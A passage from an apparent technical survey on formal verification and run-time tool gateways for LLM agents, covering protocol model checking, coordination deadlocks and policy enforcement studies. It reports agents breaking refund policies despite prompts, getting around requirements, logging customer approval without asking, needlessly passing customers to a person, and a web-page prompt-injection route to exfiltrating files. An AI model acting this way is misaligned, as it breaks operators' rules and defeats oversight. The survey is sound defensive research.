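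A review of the benchmark, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), calls the conformance score contentious, partly because an LLM decides which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the code. The benchmark's makers tested this by changing the names and level of detail in models known to be correct, and all ten variants got full marks. That suggests the benchmark scores correct models fairly, but it doesn't show that the benchmark catches every incorrect one.

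### Models that fit the traces too well

An LLM asked to make a model match some traces can do so by making the model too permissive. For example, a model in which any call can have any effect matches every trace. Cheng and colleagues saw a subtler case with Kudu, a database that uses Raft. To match a trace, the agent let each new message overwrite the end of a server's log. The trace then passed, but a delayed message in the model could now erase an entry that the servers had already agreed on. Specula detected the mistake because it also checks repaired models against the protocol's rules.

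This could lead an LLM to make the opposite mistake. Suppose it models the shop's faulty service correctly, and TLC reports the double refund. The LLM might conclude that its model is wrong and add a check for earlier refunds to `Cancel`. Cheng and colleagues expect trace validation to reject a change like this, but it can do so only if a recorded run contains a refund followed by a cancellation. The logs may not include rare sequences, so the developer should try the sequence that causes a violation on the real service before letting an LLM remove any of its steps from the model.

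### Modelling another company's API

Jaber and colleagues report that the existing S3 service alone was not an easy source for a complete description of its API, even though Amazon runs S3 and its engineers can ask the developers how it behaves. The owner of an agent often has to model another company's service from its public documentation, which may leave out a good deal. Specula's agents had to cite evidence for each invariant they wrote for 48 systems. They cited code or code comments for 87 per cent of the invariants and documentation or reference literature for only 20 per cent. Those systems are mostly databases and other infrastructure, so the figures for a payment API could be different, but the agent's owner can't read that API's code.

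Where the documentation doesn't say what happens, the model should allow every plausible outcome. For example, if the documentation doesn't say whether cancelling a refunded order refunds it again, `Cancel` should include both possibilities. TLC will then report a double refund, which the owner can replay in the provider's test environment.

Recorded calls can help too, even without access to the code. SIGOPS describes a method called transition validation, which cuts a trace into single steps and checks each one separately. In the shop, each step would consist of the order's record before a call, the call, and the record afterwards. The method gives a pass rate for every tool and shows which tools the recorded runs never used. In one test of a lock, the traces never included one of its operations, so the method could not check that operation.

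An LLM may be able to write a first version of the model from such records. In 2025, the *SysMoBench* agents that were given only traces could not produce a model that TLC could execute properly. But *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a tool that read traces of a small program using Etcd, wrote a model and an invariant, and found a violation that matched an open Etcd bug report. The bug report was newer than the training data of the tool's LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is one success on a small program, so we can't infer from it how often the method works.

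For a few simple tools, the owner can test the model quite thoroughly. The repaired refund model with two orders has only 70 cases, one for each call in each state. If each case starts with two fresh orders and follows the shortest route to its state, the full test requires 217 calls. At one call per second, that takes less than four minutes, not counting the calls that read the payment records afterwards. Those calls are needed because a service might pay the customer and then return an error, and a test that compared only the replies would miss the payment.

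The owner can also test some accidents. To imitate a lost reply, the agent's software can discard the provider's answer and resend the request with the same idempotency key. A second payment would show that the key doesn't work as the model assumes.

Even if all 70 cases agree, the service's behavior may depend on something the model leaves out. Suppose the provider looks for earlier refunds only among payments from the last 90 days. Tests on new orders would miss this, whether they used two orders or twenty, and a customer could still get a second refund on an old order. To discover the limit, the owner would have to ask the provider or test an old payment.

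Amazon can test S3 before each release, but the agent's owner may not know when a provider changes its service, so the owner can only repeat the tests on a schedule. If the tests run every night, a change made in the morning could leave the agent working from a wrong model for most of a day.

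## What model checking has found in agent systems

Most published work on model checking agent systems dates from 2026. It has found design faults in agent protocols, a small set of tools and the ways agents share data, usually with models small enough to search in minutes. The refund example enumerates, on a tiny scale, the states an API can reach when an agent is free to choose any call. No published study appears to have done this for a production API.

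### A calendar agent with three tools

Doshi and colleagues used Alloy to model their calendar agent, which can list events, update an event and send email. Like Apalache, Alloy solves a formula instead of visiting states one at a time. The user limits how many objects and steps a run may have, and Alloy searches exhaustively within those limits.

In the model, a run is a series of steps in which tools exchange messages, and each message has labels for confidentiality and integrity. The condition `private_leak` is true when private data reaches a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. When the model had no policies, Alloy quickly found a run in which private data was sent in an external email. Doshi and colleagues then added policies, such as requiring the user's confirmation before data goes to an untrusted destination, and Alloy found no more leaks. It still found useful runs, including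 one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants.

Doshi and colleagues conclude that violations cannot occur with these tools, but that result holds only within the limits of their search. They publish neither those limits nor the size of the search, so a reader can't tell whether the result covers runs of five steps or fifty. The limits hardly matter for the leak, since listing the events and sending an email is enough to cause one.

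The model also treats the labels as correct, which is hard to guarantee once an LLM has reworded the data. It counts a disclosure as safe once the user confirms it, though a real user may click "yes" without reading. Doshi and colleagues call the results preliminary and had not yet built the software to enforce the policies.

### Five agent protocols

Zheng and Zhang wrote eleven security principles as TLA+ invariants and checked them against five protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, including the best known, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For example, an agent must not pass on more permissions than it received, a credential must stop working when its session closes, and every operation must leave an audit record. TLC found 33 violations in models with two or three agents and two capabilities. Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on real software development kits and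 reference servers and confirmed violations there.

Zheng and Zhang checked rules that a protocol requires, rules that it only recommends, and rules that they added themselves, so the 33 violations shouldn't all be counted as breaches of the protocols. They don't publish how many violations belong to each group.

A follow-up by a larger team, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, gives more detail. It reports 35 findings from a revised set of eleven checks on the same five protocols, and its text makes the origin of about half of them clear:

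| Origin of the requirement | Findings |
|---|---|
| The protocol makes it mandatory | One confirmed breach, and one failure in the model that another layer of the real software prevents |
| The protocol recommends it | At least 3 |
| The researchers added it | At least 11 |

The confirmed breach concerns the MCP specification's requirement that servers sanitise tool output (remove hostile content from it). The official software kit passed five test inputs through unchanged, and three official reference servers did the same with all eleven inputs the researchers tried.

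Anyone reading a protocol could predict some violations of the added requirements. If the protocol doesn't mention audit records, its model has no step that writes one, so the first operation breaks the audit rule. Zheng and colleagues reply that reading reveals a missing requirement but doesn't show whether the bad state is reachable or provide a sequence of steps to replay. This defence is stronger for violations that are easier to overlook than a missing log, such as a counterexample in which an agent receives a permission from another agent and passes on more than it was given.

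The team ran 80 tests on real software, but its two summaries of the results are inconsistent. The first lists 12 of the 35 findings as confirmed. The second lists confirmed failures for two more protocols, ANP and ACP-Client, which the first records as found only in the specifications or as not applicable.

The verdict on ANP may also depend on which documents the model was built from. In March, Zheng and Zhang described ANP as the least mature of the five protocols, with a minimal message format and vague rules for closing sessions. In June, the larger team credited it with the strongest built-in protections and passed it on both points. The two papers expand the abbreviation differently, as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and "Agent Network Protocol", so the change may reflect different source documents.

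The later searches allow at most 12 operations, typically with about three agents or sessions and six to eight messages. TLC found each violation in under five minutes. Those violations would remain with more agents, but the checks that passed don't cover runs longer than 12 operations.

### Violations that appear when protocols are combined

Suppose an agent fetches a web page through one MCP server, and hidden text in the page leads it to read a private file through another server and send the contents out. Zheng and colleagues point out that neither server's owner is responsible for preventing this, and that no protocol assigns the job to anyone.

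Zheng and Zhang looked for such problems by joining pairs of protocol models through a bridge, which represents the software that carries data between the two protocols. Of 21 rules about these combinations, 20 failed. The follow-up checked eight combinations, and 30 of 43 rules failed. The lower share isn't evidence that the protocols had improved, because the second set contains new rules, including 12 about what the bridge itself may do.

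These failures depend heavily on how the researchers modelled the bridge. The protocols don't define one, so the researchers had to decide what it could forward, and a real bridge might filter or label untrusted text. They tested only two of the eight combinations on software, so the other six results are about models only. Four of the nine software tests inspected code or types without running anything.

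### Coordination protocols written by an LLM

A team of agents can get stuck even if every tool works, for example when two agents each hold a file that the other needs. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, used TLC to remove such faults before the agents start:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the locks on shared resources, and the channels on which agents send one another messages.
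2. It writes each agent's steps in PlusCal. Where an agent has to make a decision, the text allows every branch.
3. TLC looks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or messages left over at the end.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the LLM uses the counterexample to repair the steps, and TLC searches again.

The search covers every choice the written protocol offers, in every order the agents might act. It doesn't cover an agent that ignores the protocol, so this stand-in for the LLM is closer to a workflow graph than to an agent that chooses its actions freely.

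All 48 tasks passed, 30 on the first draft and the other 18 after one to four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hard tasks passed on the first draft. Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks. The nine tasks that involved only locks needed no repairs. Xia and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the others mainly to messages combined with retries and branches.

In the largest model, seven agents write a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. A data analyst finishes work after answering each researcher once, but a reviewer then asks one researcher for a revision. The researcher sends the analyst another request and waits forever, and then the reviewer and the editor are waiting too. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation. The smallest model had 30 states, and every search in the main experiment took less than a minute.

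These passes assume that no more than three messages wait in any channel. Xia and colleagues repeated the search at limits of three, five and seven on the five hard tasks with the most channels. Four tasks passed at every limit. The search on the fifth ran out of time at all three, although the main results count that task as verified with 775,000 states. They explain that some hard tasks need a lower limit or simpler retries, so a pass on such a task covers less than the main results suggest. Simplifying the retries can also remove behaviour that the task needs.

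Xia and colleagues then ran simulated versions of the tasks with agents based on gpt-5-mini, a small LLM. They compared four ways of coordinating the agents, with 432 runs of each:

| Coordination | Runs that met every objective | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Verified steps in the prompt, and a monitor that rejects undeclared messages and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified steps in the prompt, without that monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
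| Separate software that manages all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

TLC had found no deadlock in the verified protocols, but 8.8 per cent of the monitored runs got stuck. The monitor checks whether a message or lock belongs to the protocol but not whether the agent uses it at the right point, and some agents took steps out of order. The separate software got stuck least often, but it couldn't adapt when a tool failed and often left objectives unfinished.

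The four methods in the table differ in several ways, so the table doesn't isolate the value of model checking. A better test compared protocols that had failed TLC's search with their repaired versions, under the same monitor, on 15 tasks. The share of runs that got stuck fell from 31.1 to 14.1 per cent, and average completion rose from 72.6 to 82.1 per cent. The benefit was clearest for protocols with deadlocks and mixed for those on which TLC had run out of time. The tasks are the researchers' own. TLC did not check the quality of the agents' work, and it would also pass a protocol in which the reviewer rejects every draft forever.

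### Agents that change the same data

Agents can also interfere with one another without getting stuck. Suppose one agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the wrong flight, although no component has failed. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes this and three related problems in TLA+:

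| Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed |
| Phantom tool | An agent chooses a tool, but someone removes it before the call |
| Causal cascade | An agent relies on a result that another agent later withdraws |
| Tool-effect reordering | The software carries out two effects in the wrong order |

Database researchers have long known about similar problems, and Khan doesn't claim these are new. Agents make them harder to avoid because an LLM may take seconds or minutes between reading a value and writing a result, and because a payment or an email can't be undone the way a database write can.

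TLC produced an example of each problem with at most two agents, two stored values and four operations. The example of stale generation has only five states. A violation found in a small system can also occur in a larger one, because the additional agents can do nothing, but finding no violation in a small system doesn't rule one out in a larger one. Khan's largest complete search was of a model of agents writing code in parallel, with two agents, one stored value and three operations. TLC visited 9,348,770 states in 38 seconds. With three agents and six or nine operations, it visited more than 150 million states in ten minutes without finding a violation, but it didn't finish.

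Khan used Verus, which proves that Rust programs meet their specifications, to get results for every size. Verus checked 274 proof obligations. Some show that the programs for detecting problems in a log match the definitions of those problems, and others show that particular ways of running agents prevent particular problems. The proofs have conditions, such as that one version prevents stale generation only if every operation writes something. In a test where some operations only read, it failed to prevent 3 per cent of cases.

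Khan also reproduced two faults in real software: a reordering of tool effects in the LangGraph framework, and a lost update in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow. A lost update is a more basic fault, in which one write silently overwrites another. The deer-flow fault was already on the project's public list of open issues, and Khan triggered it with the project's own test. In a separate experiment with real LLMs, supervising agents withdrew a plan in 120 sessions, and the verified software stopped other agents from relying on it every time.

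The experiments don't show how common the problems are. Stale generation occurred in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions in three test workloads, but Khan designed the workloads with the lowest and highest rates to produce those results. Outdated values also aren't always harmful. Among those Khan's software flagged, the share that changed the agent's decision ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the agent's role.

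Timing also matters when an agent operates a running program, which may exit just as the agent is about to reply to it. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes a protocol for handling this and models a sender, an observer, the agent and the program, which may exit between any two steps. TLC and a second search program explored every order of the modelled steps and gave the same results for every configuration. Five of the seven properties failed without the protocol's rules, but all seven passed with them, and the agent could still reply to a live program or interrupt it. *RECEIPT* also reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders with real processes, so at least those four can occur outside the model. None of these tests used an LLM.

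### Checking one run and checking all runs

Work described as "model checking" does not always search all possible runs. The evaluation of *AgentVerify*, for example, only tested temporal-logic rules on recordings of a GPT-4-turbo agent in 15 synthetic scenarios, each 8 to 42 steps long.

Checking a log is fast because the time it takes grows only with the log's length, but the result applies only to the run that was logged. For example, a log that contains only `Verify` and `Refund(1)` satisfies `AtMostOnce` even if `Cancel` is faulty.

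*AgentVerify* answered 13 of 15 scenarios correctly (86.67 per cent), compared with 12 (80 per cent) for a simpler method that checks the conditions of each call separately. The paper's statistical test found no significant difference. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

An exact check of a recording can't overlook a violation of its own formula, so the two misses must have come from formulas that left something out or from the translation of the agent's actions into states. One of the paper's examples describes the violation as deleting a file and then sending an email without human approval in between, but its formula wrongly forbids the email even with approval.

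A recording may also lack the information needed to check a rule. Identifying Khan's causal cascade requires knowing whether an earlier result was withdrawn, which many logs don't record. For such logs, Khan's detector flags any value that can't be traced to a recorded write. It catches every real cascade but also flags harmless values that were there from the start.

*MANTRA* (2026), a method for building benchmarks, describes tools as a system of states and steps, then uses the description to judge whether an agent's run followed a company's procedures. In one scenario, a user requests a monitor that is already in stock, so any run that orders a new one breaks the rules. A model checker could take a similar description as input, but *MANTRA* uses its description to grade the runs that agents produce.

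The categories in Dantas and colleagues' survey can obscure this distinction. The survey lists *AgentVerify* under checks made before execution and Doshi and colleagues' work under monitoring during execution. But *AgentVerify* was evaluated on finished runs, and Doshi and colleagues did their Alloy search before any agent had run.

### How the studies compare

| Study | What it searched | Published bounds | States | Tests outside the model |
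|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | One agent with three tools | None | Not published | None |
| Zheng and Zhang | Five protocols and five combinations | 2–3 agents, 2 capabilities | Not published | 42 tests on real software |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same protocols and eight combinations | 12 operations | Not published | 80 tests on real software |
| Xia and colleagues | Coordination of 3–7 agents | 3 waiting messages per channel by default | 30 to 7.7 million | Simulated tasks with real LLMs |
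| Khan | Agents that share data | 2 agents and up to 4 operations for the examples | Up to 9.3 million in a complete search | Faults reproduced in two frameworks or applications |
| *RECEIPT* | An agent operating a running program | Every order of the modelled steps | Not published | 4 of 7 forbidden orders reproduced |

The most convincing findings are those that someone reproduced outside the model, such as the missing sanitisation in MCP and the reordered tool effects in LangGraph. Checks that passed are harder to compare because four of the six studies don't report the number of states, and few argue that larger models would behave the same way.

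None of the six studies models the records of a commercial service. In earlier work, Parakhin modelled one shared document, and the workflow graphs of Xavier and colleagues contain no stored records. Metere leaves the LLM unmodelled, much as the free-choice approach does, but aims only to prove that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. Amazon's model of S3 covers a production API but does not include an agent.

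Xia and colleagues used TLC to search 7.7 million states in under a minute, so the number of states probably isn't the main obstacle, at least for small business tools. Accurately describing another company's service is likely to be harder than writing a coordination protocol or reading a public specification.

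## Holding the running agent to the checked rules

A passed check assumes that every guard in the model also exists in the deployed system. If neither the provider nor the shop's software enforces the condition on `Refund`, the agent can refund the same order repeatedly, and TLC will still report no error.

Writing the condition into the LLM's instructions isn't enough. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with a shop policy that allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although its prompt contained the rule. It followed the policy in four of the 17 retail tasks designed to provoke violations.

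A verified plan doesn't replace enforcement either. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents plans that software had checked against an airline's policy. Across 50 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini still broke the rules 12 times and Gemini 3 Flash 22 times. When software outside the LLM also checked each call, there were no violations.

### From the model to the tool gateway

A tool gateway is software that receives every tool call from the LLM and either carries it out or refuses it. Each guard in the model becomes a condition in the gateway, and each monitor variable becomes a stored value. This sketch enforces the refund guard and the ban on outside email:

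```
def gateway(call):
    with lock:
        s = load_state()
        if call.tool not in MODELLED_TOOLS:
            return "Refused: unknown tool"
        if call.tool == "refund" and not (s.verified and s.refunds[call.order] == 0):
            return "Refused: customer not verified, or order already refunded"
        if call.tool == "email_outside" and s.seen_private:
            return "Refused: the agent has read private data"
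        if call.tool == "read_private":
            s.seen_private = True
            save_state(s)

        allowed = model_next_states(s, call)
        reply = execute(call)
        s.update(read_service_records())
        if s not in allowed:
            suspend_agent()
            return "Suspended: a person must look at this"
        save_state(s)
        return reply
```

The lock makes the guard and the call one indivisible step, as in the model. Without it, an LLM reply containing two refund calls for the same order could cause a double payment, because both calls might read a count of zero before either had paid.

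The gateway sets `seen_private` before it fetches the data, so a crash in between can't leave the LLM with private data and the bit still false. It should set `verified` only after the identity check succeeds. The refund counts must persist after the conversation ends, and every copy of the agent must share them. Only the gateway should hold the password for the payment provider, because otherwise the agent may bypass the gateway.

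A list of permitted tools can't replace the stored state, which is why some of Xia and colleagues' agents could take steps out of order even with a monitor.

### When the service leaves the model

The second half of the sketch compares what happened with what the model allows. Suppose the provider changes its software, and cancelling a refunded order now pays the customer again. After the first such cancellation, the records contain two refunds, a state that the repaired model never reaches. The gateway then suspends the agent, which is too late to stop that payment but prevents the agent from repeating the mistake with the next customer.

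Software by He and colleagues similarly compares each tool's result with a contract that specifies what the tool should return, and aborts the run if the two don't match. Their proofs about plans assume that the contracts are correct, so a wrong contract invalidates the proofs too.

The new state can also be one that the model contains but the call shouldn't have produced. If a colleague refunds order 2 by hand while the agent is looking up order 1, the records change during a call that only reads. If the model has an environment step for the colleague, it allows this change and the gateway can carry on from the new state. Otherwise, the gateway should stop. `model_next_states` therefore has to include the environment steps, or an ordinary lost reply would suspend the agent.

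Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the records while their system is working. Their software reads the relevant records before each call, so it would detect a coworker's earlier refund, but it could miss one made between the reading and the call.

### Checking each call compared with checking in advance

A run-time monitor stores only the current state, so it avoids state-space explosion. For the refund tools, the gateway needs to store only one bit for the customer, plus a status and a refund count for each order, however many states are reachable. It can also use exact dollar amounts instead of classes.

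If a rule like `AtMostOnce` is true at the start and the gateway correctly refuses every call that would break it, the rule stays true for as long as the agent runs. Dantas and colleagues conclude that the guarantees of run-time monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons, which is too pessimistic for rules of this kind.

But the gateway needs information about what each call will do. In the original shop, it was the search that revealed the second payment through `Cancel`. The search also finds violations that no refusal can prevent, such as a second payment after the network delivers one request twice.

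Obligations are harder for a monitor to enforce. It can block the agent from finishing while the shop owes a refund, but by then there may be no permitted way to pay it.

### Permitted calls that lead to a dead end

Suppose the shop changes its tools so that `cancel` only closes the order, and `refund` pays the money back afterwards. The agent may refund only to a card that `check_card` has found valid, and it may not finish while it owes a refund. For one order, there are seven states:

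| State | Card | Order | Calls the rules permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | not checked | open | `check_card` to 2 or 3, `cancel` to 4, `finish` |
| 2 | valid | open | `cancel` to 5, `finish` |
| 3 | expired | open | `cancel` to 6, `finish` |
| 4 | not checked | cancelled, refund owed | `check_card` to 5 or 6 |
| 5 | valid | cancelled, refund owed | `refund` to 7 |
| 6 | expired | cancelled, refund owed | none |
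| 7 | valid | cancelled, refunded | `finish` |

A monitor that checks only the two rules permits `cancel` at the start, because cancelling breaks neither. The agent then checks the card and finds that it has expired. The agent can't pay or finish, although the monitor permitted every call.

To avoid this, the developer can treat the graph as a game between two players. The agent chooses the calls, and the environment chooses the results, here whether the card is valid. Let $W_0$ be the states in which the agent may finish at once, and let $\mathit{post}(s,c)$ be the set of states that call $c$ can lead to from state $s$. Software then repeatedly adds states from which some permitted call is certain to lead into the set:

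$$W_{k+1} = W_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for some permitted } c,\ \mathit{post}(s,c) \subseteq W_k \,\}$$

The set starts as {1, 2, 3, 7}. State 5 joins it, because `refund` always leads to 7. State 4 doesn't, because `check_card` might lead to 6. Nothing else can join, so the final set is {1, 2, 3, 5, 7}.

The gateway now permits a call only if every possible result stays in the set. This blocks `cancel` in states 1 and 3 and allows it in state 2, so the solution adds a single guard that lets the agent cancel only after finding the card valid. A learned Markov chain could estimate how often early cancellation ends badly, but it would not rule out a bad outcome.

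TLC could have helped here too, since it would report state 6 as a deadlock. But if the model let the agent repeat `check_card` there, TLC would find a possible next step and report no deadlock, while the game would still exclude the state.

Solving the game requires the whole state graph, so state-space explosion is a problem again, but only before the agent runs. The method also assumes the worst about every result, so it would block the early cancellation even if only one card in a thousand had expired. If that is too strict, the shop can add a tool that hands the case to a person and counts as finishing, so that the agent can finish from state 6.

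### Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, checks calls while the LLM is still writing them. A developer writes rules about which calls must come before or after others. For example, the agent must look up a customer before reading an order, and that customer must own the order. Agent-C adds each proposed call to the log and uses Z3 to look for a continuation that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it rejects the call.

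With an open-weight LLM, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of a call and have the LLM generate that part again. Companies that host closed LLMs don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C prompts those LLMs again. If no acceptable call appears after a set number of attempts, Agent-C returns an error message and executes nothing.

Finding one acceptable continuation is a weaker test than solving the game. In the card example, Agent-C would permit the early cancellation, because the agent can still satisfy the rules if the card turns out to be valid.

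Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 34 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. Across all of these, the share of runs in which GPT-5 kept to the policy rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed without breaking the policy rose as well:

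| LLM | Retail, alone | Retail, with Agent-C | Airline, alone | Airline, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a task completed through a violation as a failure. An agent that gets a second chance to complete the task without a violation can turn that failure into a success. The gains for the two large LLMs are modest, and each figure is an average of only three trials. With the open-weight Qwen3-32B, tasks took 44 per cent longer on average.

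The perfect compliance score refers to the rules as Kamath and colleagues formalised them. Some of those rules require the customer's approval, which the LLM records in the log by calling an extra tool. If the LLM calls that tool without asking the customer, the log will look the same as if the customer had approved.

### MENTOR

*MENTOR*, from October 2026, turns a company's written procedures into a game graph before the agent starts. Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into temporal logic, and other LLM agents write test runs and settle disagreements about them. Ordinary software then builds the graph and marks which calls break a rule immediately, which make a later violation unavoidable, and which help fulfil an open obligation.

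While the agent works, the software tracks its position in the graph. When the software refuses a call, it returns the rule the call broke and suggests a permitted call. Agents that are told only that a call was refused often get stuck. DynaGuard, which uses an LLM to judge calls, refused one agent's calls 50 times in a row. In another task, the customer wanted a business-class flight that the manual didn't allow. AgentSpec, which enforces written rules, blocked that booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. *MENTOR* suggests the same booking in economy.

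The graph stays small because each node records only what the rules still require. It doesn't contain the arguments of calls, which Z3 checks separately, so an agent could still reach a dead end if the graph recommends a tool that has no permitted argument.

The tests used four sets of tasks from *MANTRA*, a benchmark by the same researchers, and counted a task only if the agent got it right in all five attempts. GPT-5.4 mini improved on every set:

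| Tasks | Without *MENTOR* | With *MENTOR* |
|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 77% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, and on the retail tasks it rose only from 23 to 26 per cent.

*MENTOR* relies on an LLM to convert free text, such as a customer's request, into facts that the graph can use. On one set of tasks, an agent completed 80 per cent correctly in all three attempts when GPT-4.1 did the converting, but at most 7 per cent when smaller open-weight LLMs did it without extra training. There is also no proof that the translated rules match the manual. In the *MANTRA* tests, the software let the agent finish after 25 calls even if an obligation was still open, so a shop that must pay its refunds would need stricter enforcement.

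### Soteria

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, has the LLM write a plan for each request, with branches for the different results a tool might return. Software translates the plan into Dafny and checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. If a check fails, the LLM gets the error and tries again, up to eight times.

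Plans can reuse verified sub-plans for common procedures, such as cancelling a booking. With these sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed every check, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If a plan never passes, Soteria uses the best attempt, and the run-time monitor still blocks any call that breaks a rule.

In the card example, a plan that cancels first would fail because it has a branch in which the card has expired and the run ends with a refund still owed. The LLM would have to move the card check to the start. But in the mode that He and colleagues tested, the agent may depart from its plan, and the monitor doesn't check obligations until the task ends, so the agent could still cancel too early. A stricter mode permits only the calls in the plan.

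Soteria allowed no violations in tests covering 207 tasks with four LLMs. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 52 to 88 per cent for the airline and from 46.5 to 90.4 per cent for the shop. Much of the shop's gain came from getting the agent to act. Without a plan, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a person, and it made the expected change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required one.

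The improvement is less certain for smaller LLMs. He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec 48.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so the count of zero violations refers to the final rules.

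With Opus, writing a new plan after each customer message raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. On a third benchmark, where each task needs only one plan, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### The verifier tax

Blocking bad calls doesn't always lead to more good outcomes. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) also used τ-bench, with two small open-weight LLMs and 2,970 runs. The LLM that proposed a call also judged it, using a separate prompt that contained the policy. This verifier blocked up to 94 per cent of the calls that broke the rules, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. After nearly 85 per cent of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and repeated itself or stalled until it ran out of turns. When agents did complete a task, they had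 often got around a requirement instead of meeting it.

The "tax" is the extra computation, since runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The verifier did not cause the low rate of safe success, which was already close to zero without it:

| LLM and tasks | Completed, alone | Completed safely, alone | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
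| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Agent-C raised safe task success on the same benchmark, and LLM size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B gained the most. The kind of check probably matters more. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, Kamath and colleagues measured safe task success of 25.5 per cent without a guard, 53.3 per cent with Agent-C and 9.6 per cent with DynaGuard's LLM judge. Agent-C applies fixed rules to a complete log, whereas Sah and colleagues' verifier is an LLM and keeps no lasting record of which requirements the agent has met. About 97 per cent of the retail tasks that GPT-OSS-20B completed under the verifier still contained a violation. The verifier also let a call through after rejecting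 three attempts in a row, but this happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of runs.

The two studies also count violations differently. Sah and colleagues count a run as unsafe if the agent used an identifier that didn't come from the records it had retrieved. Kamath and colleagues' rule for reading an order checks that the customer exists and owns the order, but accepts any email address the agent supplies. Some runs that passed under Agent-C might therefore have failed Sah and colleagues' audit.

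Kamath and colleagues also simulated customers with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Sah and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker LLM whose simulated customers may have been harder to help. Dantas and colleagues point out that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study and still needs independent replication.

Sah and colleagues suggest that ordinary software should reject any identifier that no earlier tool call returned. The gateway could do this with another monitor variable, the set of identifiers returned so far. The first lookup would need an exception, because the email address comes from the customer. The gateway could search the customer's messages for the address and refuse the call if it isn't there.
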